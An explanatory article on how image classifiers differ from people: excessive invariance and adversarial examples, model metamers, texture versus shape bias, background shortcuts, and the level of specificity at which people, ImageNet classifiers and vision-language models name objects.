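A network that reacts to shifts in brightness too small for people to see can also keep its answer when a different object appears in the picture, a failure called excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced extreme examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018).

### Different pictures, identical scores

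An ordinary classifier discards information about the image, so its scores aren't enough to reconstruct it. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards nothing. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and every set of numbers corresponds to exactly one image, so the network can run in reverse. A thousand of these numbers are the scores for the ImageNet categories. The classifier ignores the rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables. The network's top answer was wrong for 29.5 per cent of ImageNet test photographs, about the same as a ResNet-18 (30.4 per cent).

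Suppose photograph A shows a husky and photograph B shows a cat. The researchers' method takes the scores $z_s$ from A and the nuisance variables $z_n$ from B, and runs the network $F$ backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s^{A},\, z_n^{B})$$

The new image has exactly the same 1,000 scores as A, so the network labels it "husky" with the same confidence. But in the examples that Jacobsen and colleagues present, the images made this way look like B.

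Many images must share each set of scores, because 1,000 numbers can't distinguish all the images that 150,528 pixel values can form. The images that share a husky's scores include recognisable pictures of other things, not just huskies in different poses and places. Because a ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, the researchers adjusted an image step by step until its scores closely matched those of an unrelated photograph. They found the same failure, so the reversible design is not the cause.

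### Why training leaves cues unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training penalty, $-\ln p$, also known as cross-entropy. Let $y$ be the correct label of image $x$. Since the reversible network loses nothing, the information that the image carries about the label splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

$I(y;z_s)$ is the information in the scores, and $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ is what the ignored numbers add once the scores are known. Training increases only the information in the scores. Once the scores predict every training label, the ignored numbers add nothing, and the penalty does not encourage the model to use further cues. The ignored numbers may still predict the label on their own. In fact, a separate classifier trained on them outperformed the one that used the scores.

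To show what this can lead to, they made a version of MNIST in which the position of one extra pixel at the left edge reveals the digit. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. The pixel and the pen strokes each supply all of it, so a network that uses the pixel gains nothing by also using the strokes. An ordinary ResNet made no errors while the pixel was there. Without it, the network misclassified 73.8 per cent of the digits, compared with 90 per cent for guessing, so it had learned a little about the strokes. In another version, each digit had its own kind of background texture. When the researchers paired textures and digits at random, the error rate was 87.8 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

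Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the label into the scores. The method cut the reversible network's error rate from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent when the pixel was missing, and from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent with random textures. Despite these large improvements, the network still misclassified most digits with random textures. The researchers' proof that the method works assumes that training removes all information about the label from the ignored numbers, which is hard to achieve in practice.

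### One error, two descriptions

Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance sound like opposites, but Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same error can count as either. Take an image $x^*$ that people call a cat and the model calls a husky. Compare it with $x_1$, a photograph that both call a cat, and with $x_2$, one that both call a husky:

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x_1), \qquad O(x^*) = O(x_1)$$

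$$f(x^*) = f(x_2), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x_2)$$

The model was too sensitive to the change from $x_1$ to $x^*$, because it changed its label when it should not have. It was too invariant to the change from $x_2$ to $x^*$, because it kept its label when it should have changed it. Both are the same error on $x^*$, judged from different starting points.

The two descriptions become distinct once there is a limit on how far $x^*$ can be from the starting photograph. They also suggest different fixes, because adversarial training, the usual fix for excessive sensitivity, could make excessive invariance worse.

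### Robust models and altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether models ignore differences that people rely on. They turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, less than 3 per cent.

To make such images automatically, the researchers took a digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then copied groups of differing pixels from that image into the original, looking for the smallest set that would change which digit people saw. The altered digits did not depend on any particular model, so the researchers could test every model on the same ones. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with normal ones. For 55 of the 100 digits with a few altered pixels, at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

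Another set of alterations could change every pixel, but only by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), enough to fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. Within this limit, the automatic method changed the label people gave to 37 per cent of the digits. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor and succeeded with 88 per cent.

When digits were altered so that people read them as different digits, an undefended network matched the new human label 80 per cent of the time if a few pixels had changed, and 51 per cent of the time if all pixels could change by up to 0.4. Binary-ABS, a model designed to resist adversarial examples, matched it only 47 and 8 per cent of the time, respectively. Among networks trained against progressively larger alterations, those that could withstand more alteration matched the new label less often.

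The developers of one model had proved that, for at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits, altering each pixel by up to 0.4 could not change the model's correct label. Yet the model agreed with people on only about 60 per cent of the automatically altered digits (the paper gives both 60 and 63 per cent) and on 12 per cent of those altered by hand.

The proof is correct, and it also explains the low scores. The model kept the original label for 96 per cent of the automatically altered digits, as expected from the guarantee. People changed theirs for 37 per cent, so they agreed with the model on about 63 per cent. When the researcher altered digits by hand, people changed their label for 88 per cent, which left agreement on 12 per cent. The model largely ignored the alterations in both tests, so the drop from about 60 to 12 per cent reflects how much better the researcher was than the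 automatic method at redrawing digits.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

A guarantee of this kind is only useful if images that are close together in pixel values also look alike to people. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure of distance aligned with the oracle if, for any image $x$, every image with the same human label is closer than every image with a different one:

$$O(x_1) = O(x),\; O(x_2) \neq O(x) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

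Pixel distance is a poor measure of the differences people rely on. Sliding a 3 one pixel to the right can change more pixels than turning it into a 5, but people still read the shifted digit as a 3.

In photographs too, replacing an object can produce a change of the same measured size as noise that people can't see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. To measure the change, they squared the difference in each pixel value, added up the squares and took the square root, which gave 19. Random noise of size 19 was imperceptible when they added it to the original photograph. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise of that size changes each value by only about 5 per cent of the brightness range, whereas the pineapple changes only one part of the image.

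No limit on pixel distance is right for a photograph if some images with the same human label are further from it than the nearest image with a different label, which is at distance $\varepsilon^*$. A model made to ignore only changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ may still mislabel the more distant images that people consider the same. With a larger limit, the model will ignore a change that gives the image a new human label. A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one perfectly aligned with human labels is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

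A model can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the test set lacks the in-between images on which the model fails. The digits also share regularities that survive large alterations. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, though it would be a poor one for handwriting in general. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large alterations still did worse than the undefended network.

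Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only vision task for which anyone had built models that withstand large changes. Their limit of 0.4 is about 25 times the 4/255 used in the standard ImageNet ranking, and a change of 4/255 leaves little room to paint in a new object. The argument about distance also applies to photographs, but the trade-off was measured on digits. The trade-off may already affect some models that classify small photographs. They cite attempts to make CIFAR-10 classifiers ignore changes of 32/255, although other researchers had reliably misled human labellers with changes of 25/255.

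### Model metamers

All these tests started with a change that someone thought people would notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead used the network to determine what could change. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural image does.

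To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's response to a photograph at a chosen layer. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the response at that layer was nearly the same. Every later layer also responds nearly the same way, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also give the metamer that label.

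Groups of about 20 people sorted the images into 16 basic categories. Metamers made from the networks' early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people could recognise them. Recognition fell with each later stage and was near chance, about 6 per cent, at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The result was similar for all ten object-recognition networks, including five trained on larger datasets. It was also similar for four networks trained without category labels and for two trained to recognise spoken words.

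A noise-like metamer doesn't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of excessive invariance, because people would give it no label at all. It is closer to a fooling image. But it shows how much of a photograph a network can lose without changing its answer. Most of the loss seems specific to each network, because other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. In the digit experiments, training against alterations made models ignore more of what people notice. These results need not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues changed images within a fixed pixel distance and checked only the final label, while Feather and colleagues set no limit on distance and matched the whole response of a layer. A network may still label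 a digit "3" after it has been changed into a 5, even though its internal responses to the two images differ.

A network's resistance to attack also doesn't reliably predict whether people can recognise its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. That network blurs its internal signals slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

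Nobody can make the equivalent images for a person, because that would require a complete record of the brain's responses. The possibility that individual people have blind spots that others don't share therefore can't be ruled out. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since changes to training and design removed many of the networks' peculiarities without stopping them from recognising objects.

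### Texture and shape

A more familiar explanation for such differences is that people recognise objects by shape while networks rely on surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), tested this with images in which the two cues conflict. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. People were told that there was no right answer, then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories.

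The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these cases, the ResNet-50 in 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks in 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. People still called a cat with elephant skin a cat, but the ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant".

One reason may be that ImageNet doesn't require a network to use an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only examine patches of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot relate them to one another. Its top five answers included the correct category for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. They then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The small-patch network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only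 10.0 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81 per cent of images whose shape and texture conflicted, so texture bias comes largely from the training data.

The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs also coped better with most kinds of noise and distortion, although not with blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent, but training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised it to 76.7 per cent. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks trained on repainted photographs, and people found them just as hard to recognise as those of standard networks, so texture bias can't account for everything that networks ignore.

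Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the bias itself. They find three faults in the conflict test:

- The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape. A texture made of many clocks, for example, contains clock outlines.
- Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, so there is far more texture than shape for a network to respond to.
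- People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A network can prefer one cue when two conflict and still rely on the other when they don't. It might answer "elephant" when elephant skin fills the picture, yet depend on a cat's ears when nothing contradicts them. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured the effect on accuracy. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the tiles. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges, and to remove colour, they turned the picture grey. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

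| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The result for small tiles is the best evidence against a simple texture bias. Shuffling the tiles leaves the texture inside each one intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have stayed accurate. But the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, meaning parts such as an ear or a wheel, which small tiles cut up.

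The researchers' comparison between cues is less convincing because the alterations were not equally strong. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture might have mattered more if they had removed more of it. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet, and some modern training methods damage images in similar ways, which could make the networks better at handling shuffled images.

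Comparing people with models avoids the problem of unequal strength, because both saw the same images. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2 per cent and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20 per cent. The network therefore relied on texture more than people did, even if it relied on local shape more than on texture. The two studies describe older networks differently, but in both, those networks did much worse than people on images without the usual surface detail, although modern training closed much of the gap.

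CLIP's results were closest to people's. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text makes a model rely more on what an image means and less on its surface details. This may be part of the reason, but DeiT, a transformer trained without text, came nearly as close with small tiles. CLIP dates from 2021, so its results are a weak guide to the generative models of 2026.

Human reliance on shape isn't the right standard for every task. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test in other fields, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Relying on texture makes sense for categories such as farmland, which has no characteristic outline.

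### Cows, huskies and sheep

Networks can also rely on the surroundings and make too little use of the object itself. In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in an alpine pasture, its top five labels included "cow", with 99 per cent confidence. The other two photographs showed cows at the seaside. The labels for one included the water and the beach but no animal, and the labels for the other included "mammal" but not "cow".

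Three photographs are too few to show how common the problem is. The paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Since the background at each camera hardly changes, researchers can test the same species against familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. Beery and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on photographs from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on new photographs from those places and from nine others. The animals belonged to 15 categories, such as bobcats and coyotes.

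The network mislabelled 19.1 per cent of the animals at the familiar places and 41.0 per cent at the new ones. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1 and 19.6 per cent. Cropping nearly halved the gap, from 21.9 to 11.5 percentage points, which suggests that the background caused much of it. The rest may come from differences in lighting, camera and viewing angle, or from the background still visible in the crops. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably wasn't the cause. *WildIng* (2026) combines this collection with photographs from the Serengeti to test wildlife models in unfamiliar regions.

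The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow is even better known, but retellings often omit that researchers made it bad on purpose. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

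The researchers tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that even people with training can miss a shortcut when most of a classifier's answers are correct. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary classifiers confuse huskies with wolves.

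Janelle Shane found that systems nobody had sabotaged both reported animals that weren't there and misidentified ones that were. On her blog, AI Weirdness (2018), she reported that Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service added "sheep" to photographs of green, treeless hillsides with no sheep in them. Sheep in unusual places were mislabelled, as cats when they were indoors and as dogs when they were on leashes or in people's arms. Goats in trees were labelled birds or giraffes. Shane chose these examples to amuse. She collected most of them with another program, NeuralTalk2, so the false reports of sheep and the missed sheep may not come from the same system.

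A single shortcut can make a classifier both report objects that aren't there and miss ones that are. Suppose a classifier gives an image 2 points for a woolly animal and 3 for grass, and reports a sheep if the total is at least 3. A sheep in a field scores 5 and is correctly reported. An empty field scores 3, so the classifier reports a sheep that isn't there. A sheep in a kitchen scores only 2, so the classifier misses it. Training could easily produce these weights if most pictures of sheep show grass and few pictures show grass without sheep.

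Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. At 4 points, the classifier no longer reports sheep in empty fields, but it still misses the one in the kitchen. At 2 points, it finds the sheep in the kitchen but again reports one in every empty field. No threshold gets both right, because the empty field scores higher than the kitchen sheep. The classifier has to learn different weights, which requires photographs of sheep without grass and grass without sheep.

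Generative vision-language models can make a similar mistake when they rely on expectations learned from text, as LLaVA-1.5 did with the seven dwarfs and newer models did when answering questions about missing images. Those tests did not separate an object from its usual surroundings, so they don't show whether such models would miss a cow on a beach. A direct test would need photographs of each animal in a usual and an unusual setting, and photographs of both settings without the animal.

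## How specific are the names that people and models give to things?

A classifier can respond to the right part of a photograph and still give a name that people wouldn't use, such as "Siberian husky" where most would say "dog". People's preference for names at this middle level of specificity, called the basic level, is one of the best-known findings in the psychology of categories.

### The basic level

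Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, explained the preference by pointing out that the attributes of objects come in bundles. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and things that look like chairs are usually good to sit on. A category that matches such a bundle is useful because people can infer a lot about an object from knowing that it belongs to the category. "Chair" is such a category. The superordinate category "furniture" groups things that have little in common, and the subordinate category "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair".

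To measure this, the researchers gave each object name to twenty students, who had 90 seconds to list the object's attributes. An attribute counted if at least six students listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. After the corrections, "furniture" had no shared attributes, while chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0 and narrower kinds, such as kitchen chairs, averaged 7.8. Moving from "furniture" to "chair" therefore adds nearly all the information.

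Rosch and colleagues expressed the same idea through cue validity, which is how strongly an attribute points to a category. The total for a category $c$ is

$$V(c) = \sum_{a \in A(c)} P(c \mid a)$$

where $A(c)$ is the set of attributes that its members share, and $P(c \mid a)$ is the probability that something with attribute $a$ belongs to $c$. Suppose that chairs share a seat, a back and four legs, and that these point to "chair" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The total is 1.9. Kitchen chairs have the same attributes, but most things with a seat are not kitchen chairs, so the probabilities might be only 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. "Furniture" scores low because its members share hardly any attributes to add up.

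People also recognise objects fastest at the basic level. In one experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. When they matched, the average response took 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate ones. Basic names are often shorter and more common, which could have produced the difference, but Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, cite a later experiment with invented categories that controlled for such differences and still found the advantage.

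Young children use the basic level too. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing. The children were right 99 per cent of the time when the pair belonged to one basic category, such as two cats. When the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a fish with a car as the third picture, they were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

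In the naming experiment, students wrote a name under each picture, and about 98 per cent of the names were basic ones, such as "guitar". One group's packet contained two subordinate kinds of each object, such as a folk guitar and a classical guitar, so the basic name fit both pictures. Students in that group still used the basic name for 530 of 540 pictures. Nobody had to find a picture from its name, though, so the result doesn't contradict Mueller's point that an electrician's apprentice who hears "pliers" may need to ask which ones.

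For living things, the students' basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird". Rosch and colleagues had expected it to be "maple", "trout" and "eagle", based on anthropologists' work on plant and animal names. The students' lists gave birds in general 14 shared attributes, and particular birds such as eagles only 16. The researchers wondered whether a fish scientist would have produced a different list.

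### When people are more specific

Tanaka and Taylor tested 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new attributes for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog", and they confirmed the specific name as quickly as the basic one.

The experts also named 86 pictures, including four of dogs and four of birds, as fast as they could. Bird experts gave birds a specific name 74 per cent of the time, while dog experts did so for dogs only 40 per cent of the time. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that identifying species is the whole point of birdwatching, whereas dog experts mostly breed, train or groom one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked with the breeds in the pictures.

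Outside their field, the experts used the specific name in 21 per cent of cases and the basic name in 76 per cent. The researchers then asked them for the specific names, and left out the other 3 per cent of cases because the experts could not give them. A dog expert who called a robin a "bird" therefore nearly always knew it was a robin. This result probably doesn't extend to rarer animals, because the pictures showed some of the most familiar birds and dog breeds, such as jays and German shepherds.

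The preferred level also depends on how typical the object is. People confirm that a picture shows a penguin faster than they confirm that it shows a bird. "Robin" and "penguin" are both informative names, but a penguin is easier to identify because it looks like hardly any other bird, while a robin looks much like many others. Psychologists call the level at which people first identify a particular object its entry point, or entry level, which is "bird" for a robin and "penguin" for a penguin.

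In *Basic Level Category Structure Emerges Gradually across Human Ventral Visual Cortex*, Iordan, Greene and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to test 32 kinds of dog, flower, plane and shoe. The 11 people whose data they analysed responded faster to the basic name than to the specific one for every kind except sunflowers, clogs and cowboy boots. How specific a name people give an image therefore depends on the object and on who is looking at it.

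### The categories in ImageNet

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that links English nouns by relations such as "a husky is a kind of dog". ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 categories includes 120 dog breeds, according to Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021, *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*). They note that such a list may be right for building an expert on dog breeds, but its structure is very unlike that of an average person's categories.

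ImageNet's list is much less detailed for most other kinds of object. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, used a version in which earlier researchers had grouped the 1,000 categories under 308 basic names. Only 88 of those names covered three or more categories, so most kinds of object have just one or two, while dogs have more than a hundred. Dogs also account for over 10 per cent of the images.

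A network trained on this list receives roughly 1,300 photographs of a typical breed, each labelled with the breed's name. Hardly anyone has had that much practice identifying a breed such as the kuvasz. This helps explain why classifiers can outperform most people on breeds, and why fine-grained categories caused many of the errors made by the trained annotator who narrowly beat the best classifier of 2014. The advantage comes from the list and the training photographs, so it doesn't carry over to subjects that the list treats coarsely, such as pizza, whose varieties the same network would not have learned to tell apart.

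ImageNet's standard test also accepts only one label per image. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2014), in *A Poodle or a Dog?*, object that a picture of a dog on a couch could equally well be labelled "poodle", "puppy", "pet", "canine", "animal", "couch" or "sofa". If the official label is "dog", a system that ranks "dog" first scores higher than one that ranks "poodle" first and "dog" twentieth, although both are right. ImageNet's organisers reduced the problem by also reporting whether the official label was among a system's top five, but a system that ranks five other reasonable names above the official label is still marked wrong.

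### Wrong answers and wrong labels

When a model's answer differs from the official label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or both may be acceptable. Only someone who looks at the image can tell which.

In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's test photographs, allowing several labels per image. Recent classifiers improved on older ones by much less when scored on the new labels than on the original ones. Part of the apparent progress evidently came from matching quirks of the original labelling.

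For *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewers examined every remaining mistake that a few of the best classifiers of 2022 made on a version of the test that already accepted several labels per image. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were correct answers. About 40 per cent were obviously wrong, so better labels do not eliminate the models' errors.

Wildlife photographs have some of the worst labels. In 2022, Alexandra Luccioni and David Rolnick worked with ecologists to check 13,450 test photographs from 269 categories of wild animals. They found that 12 per cent were mislabelled, and in some categories more than 90 per cent were. Many of the categories also overlapped or had no clear definition.

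A classifier that always gave the correct name would score only 88 per cent on those photographs. One that was right 95 per cent of the time would score about 84 per cent (0.95 × 0.88) if its errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels. In practice they may be related. If the people who labelled the training photographs confused the same two species as those who labelled the test photographs, a network could learn the confusion, have its wrong answers marked correct, and so outscore a network that named the animals correctly.

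### Choosing a level

A classifier with a list of breeds can still label a photograph "dog", because its probabilities for the breeds can be added up. Suppose it gives a photograph 0.35 for husky, 0.30 for malamute, 0.25 for wolf and 0.10 for cat. An ordinary classifier would output "husky", even though by its own figures that label is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding husky and malamute gives 0.65 for "dog", including wolf gives 0.90 for "canine", and including cat gives 1 for "animal". A system that outputs the most specific label meeting a required probability would therefore output "dog" if the requirement were 60 per cent, "canine" if it were 90 per cent and "animal" if it were 95 per cent.

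Jia Deng and colleagues called this hedging in 2012 and looked for the best balance between being right and being informative. They measured how informative a category is by how far it narrows the list. With four animals on the list, "husky" leaves one of them and is worth $\log_2(4/1) = 2$ bits. "Dog" leaves two and is worth 1 bit, "canine" leaves three and is worth 0.42, and "animal" is worth nothing. The system then chooses the category with the highest value of

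$$p_c\,(r_c + \lambda)$$

where $p_c$ is the category's total probability, $r_c$ is its information in bits, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for being right. The table gives the values for the example.

| Bonus $\lambda$ | Husky | Dog | Canine | Animal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.00 | Husky |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.50 | Dog |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.00 | Canine |
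| 5 | 2.45 | 3.90 | 4.87 | 5.00 | Animal |

The method raises the bonus until its answers to a set of test images reach the required accuracy. A target of 90 per cent therefore applies to the average over many images rather than to each one.

Hedging depends on the classifier's probabilities being realistic. If a classifier gives a photograph of a carpet 90 per cent confidence for "Irish terrier", the total for "dog" is also at least 90 per cent, so hedging does not help anyone detect that there is no dog. Broader names are not always safer either. Facebook's software, for example, applied the label "primates" to a video of Black men.

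"Canine" is also an odd thing to call a dog. Hedging finds a name that is probably correct, not the one that people would use. Wang and colleagues adapted a method from earlier research that looks for the natural name instead. Starting from a specific category $v$, it considers that category and every broader one above it in WordNet, and picks the name $w$ with the highest value of

$$\beta\,\varphi(w) - (1-\beta)\,\psi(w,v)$$

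The first term rewards common names. Wang and colleagues computed $\varphi(w)$ as the logarithm of how often the name $w$ appears in the titles, descriptions and tags of 100 million entries on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The second term penalises distance, and $\psi(w,v)$ is the number of steps from $v$ up to $w$. The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two terms.

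For example, suppose that "Siberian husky" appears a thousand times, "dog" ten million times and "animal" a million times. With logarithms to base 10, their naturalness scores are 3, 7 and 6. Suppose also that "dog" is two steps above "Siberian husky" and "animal" is five steps above it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the totals are 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5, so the method picks "dog". With $\beta$ at 0.1, distance matters more, so the method picks "Siberian husky".

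Wang and colleagues used the method to group categories that people might use for the same object, then tested the groups on 8,091 photographs with five human captions each. A score between 0 and 1 measured how well the classifier's ranking of labels matched the nouns in the captions. The score rose from 0.345 with almost no grouping to 0.540 with the broadest groups. But grouping the categories at random also raised it to 0.447, because a shorter list is easier to rank, so about half of the improvement may have had nothing to do with natural names. Broad groups also make the labels less informative, which does not lower the score.

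A method that only moves up a hierarchy cannot reproduce every name people use. Many people would call a rhea, a large South American bird, an ostrich, but an ostrich is a different bird that looks similar, not a broader category that includes rheas. The method also gives every photograph of a category the same name, even though "dog" or "animal" might suit a distant husky better.

### Training with broader labels

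Peterson and colleagues tested the effect of training labels by comparing a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories with one of the same design trained on the 308 basic names. The first network's features put dogs in several clusters, while the second network's put them in one. The second network's features also better matched people's ratings of how similar two pictures are, and they separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels marked that division.

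If people see one Dalmatian and hear that it is a "dax", they often accept poodles and retrievers as daxes too, but not cats. After seeing three Dalmatians, they are less willing to include other breeds. Peterson and colleagues simulated this by measuring how far each test picture was from the example in a network's features. The network trained on ImageNet's own categories extended the word to other breeds very weakly. Networks trained on basic names, alone or together with specific ones, did so more strongly.

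The simulation is weaker evidence on the effect of seeing three Dalmatians than on the preference for the basic level. That preference came from the networks themselves, but Peterson and colleagues multiplied the distances by the number of examples, so their formula would make any network more cautious after three examples than after one.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the order in which networks learn labels matters. They used photographs from 30 basic categories, three in each of ten superordinate categories such as "mammal" and "vehicle". They trained four small convolutional networks of the same design, one on basic labels only, one on superordinate labels only, and two on both, in opposite orders. They then altered test photographs and checked how often each network's features still matched the right category.

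The network that learned superordinate labels first and basic labels second was the most robust to noise and blur. Its lead was small or absent when the researchers shifted the objects or changed the brightness. It was only slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs than the network trained only on basic labels, identifying the basic category 88 per cent of the time compared with 90 per cent. Two-stage training can't fully explain the robustness, because the network that learned the labels in the reverse order was also trained in two stages.

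On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the same network chose the shape in 59 per cent of the answers that matched either cue. The reverse order gave 55 per cent. The networks with only one kind of label chose texture more often than shape. Some of Burgert and colleagues' objections to this kind of test apply here too.

Ahn and colleagues also compared the networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed photographs from the same categories. The network that started with superordinate labels had the highest average correlation with the scans (0.538), but this was not significantly higher than the correlation for the network trained only on basic labels (0.496). The results for noise and blur are the best evidence that broad labels help, but they come from small networks with 30 categories. It is uncertain whether starting with broad labels would help a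 modern model trained on millions of captions as much.

### What vision-language models call things

Vision-language models learn names from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to name things at the level of specificity that people prefer. Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that such models favoured moderately specific names. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two small open models that answer in free text, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo (7 billion).

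Sawyer and colleagues asked two models, Llama and Molmo, to describe the main subject of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. The photographs came from the Ecoset collection, 50 for each of 565 categories. An answer counted as basic if it contained the category's name, as 60 per cent of Llama's answers and 52 per cent of Molmo's did. Because both rates are above 50 per cent, the researchers conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do.

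The word count supports a weaker conclusion. "Sports car" counts as basic because it contains "car", although it is a subordinate name. A correct synonym such as "jet" for an aeroplane doesn't count, and neither does a misidentification, so the other 40 or 48 per cent of answers could be more specific, less specific or wrong. Ecoset's makers chose its categories for being common and concrete, and didn't test which names are basic. The students in the experiment by Rosch and colleagues used basic names about 98 per cent of the time, but the scoring was so different that the two figures can't be used to measure how far the models fall short.

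A better scoring method would place each answer in a hierarchy, as the six grades in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* do. Calling a bald eagle a "bird" would no longer count as the same kind of failure as calling it a "dog".

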